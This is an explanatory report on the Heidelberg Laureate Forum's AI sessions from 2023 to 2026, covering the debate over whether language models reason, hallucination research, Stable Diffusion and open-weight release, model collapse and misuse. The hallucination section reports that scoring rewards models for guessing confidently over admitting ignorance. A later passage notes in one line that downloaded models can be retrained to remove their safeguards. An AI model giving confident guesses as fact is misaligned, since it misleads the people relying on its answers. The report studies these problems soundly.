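# Heidelberg Laureate Forum sessions on generative AI and its risks, 2023 to 2026

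## What are the Heidelberg sessions on AI, and who spoke in 2023?

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum (HLF) is an annual meeting in Heidelberg, Germany, where winners of the top prizes in mathematics and computer science spend a week with 200 young researchers. The forum held a full session on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016 and has returned to the topic every year since 2021. On 29 September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the tenth forum held two panels on AI back to back. One, "Generative AI: Promises and Perils", was about systems that produce new text or images. The other was titled "How Do We Ensure AI Benefits Humans?"

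### The forum and its formats

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum (2026) defines a "laureate" as someone who has won at least one of five prizes. Two are for mathematics, the Abel Prize and the Fields Medal, and two are awarded by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Turing Award and the ACM Prize in Computing. The fifth is the Nevanlinna Prize, for the mathematical side of computer science, which the International Mathematical Union now awards as the IMU Abacus Medal. A Nobel Prize does not qualify, although one Nobel winner gives a guest lecture each year. The young researchers range from undergraduates to postdocs and have to apply.

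The Klaus Tschira Stiftung, a German foundation that promotes the natural sciences, mathematics and computer science, funds the forum. It set up the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation, which organises the week. Heidelberg University and the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies are the scientific partners, and the bodies that award the prizes also support the forum. Attendance by laureates varies a good deal. Fatesingh and Parida, in *10th Anniversary of Heidelberg Laureate Forum*, count 32 laureates in 2023, along with young researchers from more than 60 nations. For 2026, the forum announced 21 laureates.

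The speakers vary by format. Laureates give most of the plenary lectures, speaking for 45 minutes or an hour about their own fields. A Spark Session consists of several short Spark Talks, also by laureates. In 2023, the format's first year, each talk ran 15 to 20 minutes. Panels include both laureates and invited experts, with a moderator who is often a science journalist, so panelists can respond immediately to claims about AI.

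That difference matters for 2023 because AI also came up outside the two panels. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Program Overview* (2023) lists the cryptographer Adi Shamir as the speaker for "The Insecurity of Deep Neural Networks", a lecture about how easily attackers can fool such systems. Two days later, on 28 September, Martin Hellman gave a Spark Talk called "Existential Threats of AI", and Joseph Sifakis gave one called "Safe AI – A Systems Engineering Perspective". All three hold the Turing Award, so more laureates gave talks on the dangers and weaknesses of AI that week than sat on the two AI panels, which had two laureates between them.

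### The Hot Topic label

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Structure of the Forum* defines the Hot Topic as a session in which a panel of experts discusses, from various perspectives, a subject that is prominent in public debate and matters to the public. It also implies that every forum has one.

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum has officially made AI a Hot Topic at least three times. The first was in 2016, under the title "AI: From Lofty Dream to Technology Driver" (Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Hot Topic Session 4th HLF*). The 2022 Hot Topic was deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers. In 2024 the forum had two Hot Topics, the climate crisis and how learning in machines differs from learning in people (the latter recorded in Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Hot Topic: The Paradox of Artificial Intelligence*).

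In 2023 the "Hot Topic" label was not official. The organisers did not use it for either AI panel in the programme, the timetable or the titles of the recordings, *Panel Discussion: Generative AI* and *Panel Discussion: AI & Public Interest*. In its press release of 8 September 2023, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum (2023) announced both panels and promised a "special focus" on artificial intelligence, again without the label. The forum's online archive has no Hot Topic page for 2023 either, but that alone is weak evidence because the archive also lacks one for 2021 and 2024, when there certainly were Hot Topics.

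The confusion over the "Hot Topic" label is understandable. *The 10th Heidelberg Laureate Forum in Sketchnotes*, a post by Rojas-Molina on the organiser's own blog, called generative AI probably "the" hot topic of the year, using the phrase in lower case and in its ordinary sense. The organisers also use the label inconsistently. In 2025 they titled two linked panels "The Machine-Learning Revolution in Mathematics and Science", without the label, but referred to "our Hot Topic panel on Machine Learning" in the notice for that evening's karaoke (Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Program overview*, 2025). The 2026 panel on AI in mathematical research did not have the label.

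### What laureates had said before 2023

On the last day of the September 2021 forum, which was held online, five laureates discussed advances in mathematics and computing. Douglas (2021) covered the session for the Computing Community Consortium in *What Does the Future of Math and Computing Hold?* Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, asked the others whether AI's potential dangers worried them and whether anyone could rely on it for critical tasks. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, saw no huge danger at the time, apart from worrying cases such as lethal autonomous drones. He thought future uses, for example in bioengineering, could end civilisation, but that the root of the problem was largely the social and political question of who gets access to dangerous tools. Yann LeCun, who shared the award, agreed and saw privacy as a matter of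 governance too. Bengio has since become far more alarmed, and from 2023 on he has warned that AI systems could themselves threaten humanity. He has also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that *Next Phase of Intelligence*, published by Digital Watch, describes as focused on AI reliability and safety.

At the 2022 Hot Topic, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, said that machine learning amplifies unjust biases in its training data and rewards surveillance and intrusive data collection, according to *A Hot, Hot Topic Hits the Stage at #HLF22* (Mihai, 2022). Vallor also asked whether computer scientists and large technology companies have the "social license" to reshape society on everyone's behalf (Gorman, in *Hot Topic*, gives the passage at length). Bengio worried about uses ranging from the military to "Big Brother", and doubted that existing political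 organisations could cope.

### The two panels of 29 September 2023

For the last day of the 2023 forum, the participants travelled to the campus of the software company SAP in nearby St. Leon-Rot. Both panels took place in its main auditorium, the first from 10:45 to 11:45 and the second from 11:45 to 12:30.

The first session was about generative AI, a subject new enough that the organisers defined it in the abstract. They described it as AI that produces new material whose statistical structure resembles that of its training data. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is generative AI for text. It is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. The model writes an essay or answers a question by repeating this prediction and adding each result to the text so far.

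Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work differently. In training, the developers add a tiny amount of noise to a picture hundreds or thousands of times, until only noise is left. The model learns to reverse these steps. It can then start from fresh noise and produce a new picture that resembles the ones it learned from. In its basic form, neither procedure checks whether the output is true.

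Anil Ananthaswamy moderated. A former staff writer at *New Scientist*, Ananthaswamy was then journalist-in-residence at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies and was writing a book on the mathematics of machine learning. There were four panellists:

- Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University, won the 2011 ACM Prize in Computing for work on computational complexity (how much computation a problem needs), algorithms and optimisation. By 2023 Arora was also studying the theory of deep learning.
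- Sébastien Bubeck was a research manager at Microsoft Research, with a background in optimisation and in the robustness of machine learning. Bubeck and colleagues had written the "Sparks of AGI" paper on the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person.
- Björn Ommer, a professor at the University of Munich, headed the computer vision group that developed Stable Diffusion.
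- Margo Seltzer, a professor at the University of British Columbia, worked on computer systems: databases, file systems and methods for recording where data comes from. Seltzer's interests also included machine learning models that people can interpret.

Two of the four had a professional stake in how the audience saw particular products, because Ommer's group had made one and Bubeck had made a strong claim about another. That stake is relevant context for any quotation from them, but it is no reason to discount what they said, since they also knew those systems better than almost anyone. Seltzer, the systems researcher, had the least to do with building generative models.

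The organisers had asked the panel whether LLMs can reason or are just extremely good at matching patterns. They also asked what generative AI reveals about the human brain, and what happens when the internet fills up with LLM output and the next generation of models trains on it and amplifies the errors.

The second panel was smaller and less technical. Susan D'Agostino, technology correspondent at the news site *Inside Higher Ed* and a journalism fellow at Columbia University, moderated a conversation between Cerf and Afua Bruce. Cerf shared the 2004 Turing Award with Robert Kahn for designing TCP/IP, the internet's basic communication protocols. He had worked at Google since 2005, though the forum's programme does not list an employer for him. Bruce ran ANB Advisory Group, a consulting firm for organisations that fund, develop or use data and technology responsibly. She was also an adjunct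 professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had a background in software engineering and data science, and had written a book on how technology can advance equity.

D'Agostino's panel planned to discuss how well universities teach ethics alongside technology, which risks the pioneers of computing failed to foresee, and what young researchers might do differently. The organisers wrote in the abstract that some Turing Award recipients had "expressed deep concerns" about the direction and speed of AI. Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award for deep learning, were not on either panel.

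Of the six panellists, only Arora and Cerf were laureates, and neither had won a prize for machine learning. The other four were invited experts, so the 2023 panels do not represent the views of the laureates as a group.

### How good is the record?

The video recordings are the best evidence, and the only adequate source for exact wording, tone and who replied to whom. The organisers recorded the whole 2023 scientific programme and put it on YouTube. The two AI panels are also in the online catalogue of TIB, a German national library for science and technology.

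The abstracts and biographies predate the event, so they are good evidence for the line-up and for what the organisers hoped the speakers would discuss, but not for what anyone said. Even line-ups can change. For the 2022 Hot Topic session, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Hot Topic 9th HLF 2022* (2022) lists Hinton as a panellist and omits LeCun, but everyone who wrote about the session afterwards places LeCun, not Hinton, on stage.

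The main written account of the 2023 discussions is Mihai's post on the organiser's blog, *The Dawn of Generative AI*. The post is useful and readable but short. It reduces an hour and three-quarters of talk to about thirty quoted sentences, including two from Bruce, and does not mention D'Agostino. On the most disputed question of the first panel, Mihai reports that "most of them" took one side, quotes two people who did, and does not identify the rest.

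It is also hard to tell the speakers' words from Mihai's. A long passage on the benefits and risks of AI-written news follows a remark by Cerf, but it has no quotation marks, and Cerf may have said all of it or none. The "primary conclusions" near the end are also in Mihai's wording. The host publishes the blog and has an obvious interest in making the sessions sound lively and worthwhile. The blog's direct quotations are decent evidence of what speakers said, but speakers may also have made points that it leaves out.

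Even the quotations need some care, because two reports of the 2022 panel contradict each other. In Mihai's post, LeCun says that many claims that deep learning "can do this or that" have proved false. In Bennie Mols's report for the ACM's magazine, LeCun says this of claims that deep learning "can't do this or that" (Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* (2022)). Mihai's version makes LeCun, the most optimistic person on the panel, sound like a sceptic. Mols is probably right, because in both versions LeCun goes on to say that deep learning had recently done things nobody imagined, which follows much more naturally from "can't".

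That check was possible because an outside magazine had covered the 2022 session. Almost everything written about the 2023 panels comes from the host. Fatesingh and Parida wrote about the tenth forum as outsiders, but their article is an overview of the anniversary week and its formats, so it cannot be used to check Mihai's account of what the panellists said.

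## Did the 2023 panel think language models reason or repeat?

Two of the four panellists, Arora and Bubeck, said that the best language models do more than repeat their training data, and Bubeck suggested that these models may have a form of intelligence. The written record does not show where Seltzer and Ommer each stood. Mihai writes that most of the panellists rejected the label "stochastic parrot" for the most advanced models, so at least one of the two probably agreed. However, Mihai quotes Seltzer only on errors and public understanding, and Ommer only on how image generators work and who should have access to them. Mihai adds that the debate reached "no clear conclusion".

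### What "stochastic parrot" means

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They describe such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". That description makes two claims, and evidence against one does not necessarily refute the other.

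The recombination claim is that a model only combines pieces it has already seen, and the meaning claim is that it has no access to what they mean. Bender and colleagues treat a language as a system of signs, each pairing a form (sounds or letters) with a meaning. Training text supplies only the forms. A model also has no intention to communicate and no picture of its reader, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. The researchers argue that if the output seems coherent, it is because people automatically imagine a writer who meant something by it.

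The paper also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on them. But it came out two years before GPT-4, and its main example of fluent machine text is from the older GPT-3.

The recombination claim is hard to test as stated, because every new sentence recombines old words, including the sentences people write. Testing it requires deciding what counts as a piece, and Arora defines the pieces as skills.

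### Arora's argument

On the panel, Arora said that advanced models have "some level of composition", and that mathematics can show this without access to the training data. This would be useful if true, because companies like OpenAI keep their training data secret. Mihai does not name the proof, but it is almost certainly the one in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which Arora had published two months earlier with Anirudh Goyal, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

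Arora and Goyal treat language as a huge collection of short texts. Understanding each text takes several skills, which they assume are drawn at random from a very long list. One of their examples is a classic test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of "because" and some knowledge of councils and protests. They test a language model's understanding with multiple-choice questions, in this case "Who feared violence?" The model's competence at a skill is how often it answers correctly on texts that require that skill.

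They then bring in a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's prediction error falls as developers enlarge it. In the version they use:

error = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms are avoidable error and roughly halve when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that wrong answers to the comprehension questions rise and fall with this avoidable error.

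Each text needs a random mix of skills, so a small set of misunderstood texts cannot include a large share of the texts for many skills at once. A model that makes fewer errors overall is therefore more competent at most skills. The theorem gives bounds such as "at least 80% of skills go wrong in at most 16% of their texts".

Arora and Goyal move from single skills to combinations by joining the texts in pairs and treating each pair of skills as one composite skill. A joined text counts as a failure if the model fails on either half, which can double the error rate. Making the model ten times larger halves the error rate, offsetting that increase. The larger model should then handle pairs of skills as well as the smaller one handled single skills, and another tenfold increase should let it handle sets of four.

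The last step is counting, illustrated here with invented round numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, which makes about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 100 tokens, has 100 billion passages. If each passage shows one set of five, the corpus contains at most about 1.2% of the sets. Now suppose the model writes a good passage for 30% of sets chosen at random. At most 1.2 of those 30 percentage points can come from sets seen in training, so nearly all its successes are new combinations. The calculation depends on the size of the corpus but not its contents. In *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a talk given ten weeks after the panel, Arora (2023) also assumed a size of "about 10 trillion".

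The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each passage showed ten skills instead of five, it would contain 252 different sets of five, and the corpus could contain every possible set three times over. The argument also fails for sets of four, because there are only about 41 billion of them, fewer than the number of passages. An unseen set of five might therefore be only modestly new, a familiar set of four with one skill added. Asking for a particular topic as well makes the argument much safer, because 100 topics give 100 times as many possible combinations.

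### The Skill-Mix test

The theory predicts that larger models will combine more skills, but it does not show that any actual model does. A month after the panel, Arora's group published a test of this, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, that all have a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they picked a topic and a number of skills at random and asked the model for a few sentences on the topic that displayed all the skills. The researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

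When the topic was duelling and the skills included metaphor, everyday physics and self-serving bias, GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast. Victory was as certain as a falling object, and only uneven ground could explain a defeat. (It used one sentence too many and corrected this when asked to check.)

GPT-4 was also the main grader. It gave a point for each skill, plus one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The table gives the percentage of skill combinations that earned full marks, counting the best of three attempts. In the stricter version, Yu and colleagues left out 17 very common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

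| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

To find out whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers, Yu and colleagues estimated how often a given combination of skills and topic would occur in RedPajama, a public training corpus they used because OpenAI's is secret. Their upper estimate was 0.07 occurrences for five skills and 0.001 for six. They called a model "beyond stochastic parrots" if more than a third of its successes had to be new, which requires a success rate above 1.5 times that estimate. GPT-4 scored 12% with five skills, just above the 10.5% threshold, and 8% with six, where the threshold was 0.15%.

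The six-skill result is therefore much stronger evidence than the five-skill result. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Rhetorical devices probably cluster in some kinds of writing, such as speeches, and even a little clustering would invalidate the five-skill result. The six-skill result would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of about 50.

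The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 was grading its own work, and Yu and colleagues noticed that models give higher scores to related models. Human graders might not have done better. When five language researchers tried the grading, their scores differed from one another more than GPT-4's differed from their average.

Ananthaswamy, the panel's moderator, reported in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) that Geoffrey Hinton called the theory "the most rigorous method I have seen" for showing that GPT-4 is more than a parrot. Bender declined to comment, citing lack of time.

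Hinton is right about the recombination claim, at least if the pieces are skills, because GPT-4 almost certainly combined some of them in ways it had never seen. This doesn't settle the meaning claim. Arora and Goyal measure understanding by correct answers, and Bender and colleagues had argued that a system can answer correctly without understanding anything. More evidence of the same kind is unlikely to change either side's mind.

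The work also doesn't show that what a model writes is true. Arora told Quanta Magazine that it is an argument for originality, and that a model writing what nobody has written before "has to hallucinate". The theory also predicts that models master common skills sooner, and GPT-4's five-skill score fell from 24% to 12% when Yu and colleagues removed the most common skills.

### Bubeck's claim and the "Sparks" paper

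Bubeck answered the parrot charge quite differently from Arora. Citing a poem by ChatGPT about mathematical proofs, Bubeck granted that synthesizing information could be called "stochastic parrotry", but asked "isn't this the essence of intelligence?" On this view, mathematicians do the same when they look for what many different situations have in common.

This is mostly a claim about what the word "intelligence" should cover. Arora denies that models only recombine what they have seen, while Bubeck thinks recombining is nothing to look down on. The comparison with mathematicians is incomplete because they also have to find out whether the common pattern really holds, and a poem can be charming even if the proof in it is wrong.

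Bubeck had made the larger case six months earlier, in the "Sparks" paper on GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the "Sparks" evidence as GPT-4's success on novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. According to The Register (2023), Bubeck's team concluded that GPT-4 "can manipulate complex concepts, which is a core aspect of reasoning". On Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, Bubeck said that earlier models had never really grasped the concept of a cat or a dog, but that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn".

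The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design or training data, so outsiders could not tell whether a task was new to the model. Marcus also relayed a warning that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to the training data, which would spoil later tests. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" but then makes "really over-the-top claims".

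Arora's method partly answers Marcus, because random combinations of skills can be new even if nobody outside the company has seen the training data. Bubeck used this argument in Quanta Magazine, saying that a model that really combines four skills out of a thousand "must be doing generalization". This is a good reply on novelty, but it does not establish general intelligence.

The most informative criticism came from experiments at Arora's own university. In the month of the panel, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that next-word prediction affects everything a model does. They found that GPT-4 did much better when the right answer was a likely string of words, even on tasks with a single right answer, where its likelihood should not matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely.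 When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

The type of task also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher that is popular online. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places instead, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," although the sentence was about something that had not been exactly planned from the beginning. Switching from 13 to 12 would make little difference to a person who understood the procedure.

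Arora could still be right given these results, since a model can form new combinations and still drift towards familiar text. But the results are evidence against treating GPT-4's best performances as a guide to its general ability, as the "Sparks" paper did. McCoy and colleagues left open the possibility of sparks of general intelligence, but they thought that tests designed for people would miss weaknesses that people do not have.

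Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, debated McCoy in December 2024, again with Ananthaswamy as moderator. The motion in the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024) was whether current methods of scaling up models were enough to produce the new proof techniques that major open conjectures need. This is a better question than whether a poem shows intelligence, because we can test the answer against what happens.

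### What later studies found

Research from 2026 has found both recall and fresh computation, sometimes in the same models. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), the researchers changed the numbers in mathematics problems so that the original answers were wrong. When the models had to answer without writing out new reasoning, they still gave the original answer in around 30% of cases. That share fell when they could reason afresh, to below 20% in most languages for a 32-billion-parameter model. Rewording the problems did little to reduce the number the models solved, although the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was right. They concluded that models largely recompute their answers, which supports Arora, although the 30% figure still shows substantial recall.

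*Beyond Memorization* (2026) supports the opposite view. The researchers asked models to design a simple machine that reads a string of letters one by one and accepts only strings that obey certain rules. Every model scored 100% on a familiar set of rules. The researchers then added a rule about the order of the letters and changed another to apply to the fourth-last letter instead of the third-last. Every model failed this version when given a plain request with no hints. GPT-5.1, a much later model than GPT-4, was among those that made systematic errors.

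The researchers took this as a sign that the earlier success came from retrieving patterns. That may be right, but the new task was also harder. A rule about the fourth-last letter typically needs a machine with 16 internal states, while one about the third-last needs 8, so some of the failure may be due to the machine's size rather than the task's novelty. *MemoReason* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier work that compared models on real and fictitious facts. That work used different questions for each, which could explain the whole gap in performance.

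Chess separates reasoning from memory more cleanly, because a model can handle well-known positions by recall, but recall alone is not enough for new ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that models have persistent weaknesses outside their training data.

At the 2025 forum, Arora said that people should have abandoned the parrot view when GPT-4 came out, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*. That seems fair for the strict version of the view, which holds that models can only reproduce combinations they have seen. How much of a model's success comes from reasoning and how much from memory is still "an open question", according to *MemoReason*.

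## Which risks did the 2023 speakers name, and what did they propose?

According to Mihai, Seltzer worried about models stating errors confidently, Ommer about a few companies controlling the technology, Cerf about unforeseen misuse, and Bruce about bias. In the first panel's abstract, the organisers had also raised the risk that models would learn other models' mistakes. Only Ommer proposed a remedy that already existed. The others mostly recommended better habits, such as explaining AI more clearly or thinking about fairness earlier.

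### Confident errors

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Seltzer described AI as "sometimes wrong, but never uncertain", and thought the public did not understand this. Seltzer blamed the experts, saying, "I don't think we've done a good job at explaining these hallucinations." The advice in Mihai's post to check whatever an AI says is Mihai's own.

Researchers can explain hallucinations much better now than they could in 2023. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

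Part of the problem comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

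The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in a text is a guide to how many never appear.

Two months after the panel, Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a simpler version of this result as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, which the first stage of training encourages. Despite the 2023 title, the 2025 paper argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

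In the second stage of training, when developers refine the model's answers, they could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

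Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question:

average score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × penalty

Here p is the chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when p is greater than t, so a penalty of 3 requires 75% confidence. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

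Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and blaming public tests is convenient for a company that sells models. A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for anyone else. But its models would then do worse on the leaderboards that customers look at, which gives it a real incentive not to.

Seltzer's "never uncertain" also describes the text models write better than the probabilities they compute. GPT-4 had much of the uncertainty she found missing before the second stage of training, when its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2025) argued that the second stage destroys this match by treating "I don't know" as no better than an error.

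OpenAI's 2025 research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give it −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4.

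OpenAI had picked questions that were hard for earlier models, so 26% is not an error rate for everyday use. Both models are also more than a year old now. According to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, hallucinations "have become less common". That is progress, but Seltzer's concern still applies, because people may check less carefully as errors become rarer, and they still can't tell from a confident tone which answers to check.

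### Control by a few companies

Ommer regarded generative AI as a critical technology for society and did not want its development to be "just in the hands of a few companies". He wanted Stable Diffusion to run on consumer hardware costing 300 or 400 euros. His group made image generation much cheaper.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, meaning that it turns noise into a picture step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that the developers added to its training pictures, and they adjust the network to reduce its error:

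error = average of (noise added − noise predicted)²

The model makes a picture by repeating this prediction at every step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the usual number of steps at between 25 and 1,000 in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, a paper from Ommer's group. Earlier models processed every pixel at every step. Training the best of them often took hundreds of days of processor time, and producing 50,000 pictures took about five days on a powerful chip.

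Rombach and colleagues trained a separate network to compress pictures and restore them afterwards, and ran the diffusion process on the compressed versions. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion compresses it to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384. According to Bilkent University's *Stable Diffusion, How Does It Work?*, that is 48 times fewer. The model runs all its diffusion steps on the small grid and converts the result to pixels once, at the end.

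This works because most of the data in a picture describes detail that people barely notice. The diffusion model can handle what the picture shows, while the other network fills in the fine texture. But too much compression loses information. When Rombach and colleagues shrank each side of the picture by a factor of 32, quality soon stopped improving, while factors of 4 to 16 gave a good balance. The speedup is also smaller than the factor of 48 suggests. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, a version that shrank each side by a factor of 4 was at least 2.7 times as fast as one that worked on pixels.

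Even with the saving, Stable Diffusion took so much computing power to train that very few could have produced it. Stability AI, the company that released it, wrote in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that it had trained the model for a month on a cluster of 4,000 high-end chips. According to the same post, the finished model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and took a few seconds per picture, so anyone with a decent gaming computer could use it.

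Ommer offered an answer to this six weeks after the panel, in LMU's *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms* (2023). He argued that the expensive training is needed only once, and users can then adapt the model with their own data. A hospital, for instance, would not have to send patient records to a foreign company. Ommer admitted that this still leaves users short of computing power, and called for centralised public computing infrastructure in Germany.

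In the same interview, Ommer said that models were no longer becoming more intelligent simply through more computing power and data. This proved a poor guide to where AI was going. Developers kept scaling up while also improving their training methods, and the models became far more capable. But this mistake arguably strengthens Ommer's case for wider access, because companies with the most computing power have an even larger advantage if scaling keeps improving models. He was still making the case for wider access in April 2026, in a film presented in MCML's *Björn Ommer* (2026).

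Open models are still available, although Ommer feared they might disappear. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Users therefore have more independence than he feared, but well-funded companies train most of the open models too, so control over what gets built is still fairly concentrated.

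The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or fix a safeguard, but once people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. CFG's *Beyond the binary* makes this point but also credits open models with enabling research and broadening access. Misuse is also harder to trace when a model runs on someone's own computer, a problem IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* mentions in its summary of the 2026 safety report.

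Some of this misuse is extremely serious. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, counted 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The charity mentions the spread of open-source video models as part of the background, and cautions that its counts depend on where its analysts look. Its combined total for images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the videos came from open models, or how many offenders would have found another tool without them.

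Defenders of open release can reply that closed models also get misused, and that keeping models closed reduces outside research and privacy and increases dependence on a few suppliers. This is a good argument for releasing models whose worst likely uses are limited. It is much weaker for a model that could do severe harm, because the harm can't be reversed and the benefits of openness can usually be delayed for more testing. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion first to researchers and then to the public, which gave it time to find problems but no way to deal with those it found later.

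### Models trained on model output

Mihai does not report that any speaker answered the organisers' question about models that train on AI-generated text, but researchers answered much of it within a year.

Shumailov and colleagues gave a pessimistic answer in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

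Rare material disappears first. Suppose that 1% of texts mention some unusual fact, and a model writes 100 texts to train the next model. Even if the model has exactly a 1% chance of mentioning the fact in each text, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 texts mentions it. The next model then cannot learn it. Over many generations, these losses add up, and each model also adds its own errors.

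The experiment was harsh because each generation lost most or all of the original human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the existing data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grew with every generation when new output replaced the old data, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its original level when the data accumulated. Their language and image models also did not collapse when they kept the real data.

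Accumulation is the more realistic assumption, since most old web pages stay online when new ones appear. Developers can also choose which machine-written text to use. Bubeck could have cited *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), published three months before the panel, in which Bubeck and colleagues trained a small programming model partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model beat most open models, including much larger ones, on coding tests.

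The organisers' narrower worry about amplified mistakes has held up better than the idea of general collapse. Kalai and colleagues note that models can reproduce factual errors in their training text. If a model invents a date and a hundred websites copy it, the next model's training text will contain little evidence against that date. Keeping older human-written text in the training data helps only if that text contains the right date.

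### Misuse and bias

On the second panel, Cerf compared AI with the internet, whose designers had tried and failed to predict all the ways people would abuse it. He called this a "failure of imagination". He concluded that nobody can be sure people will not abuse a released technology, and that developers should think about "risk factors" rather than make "a binary decision".

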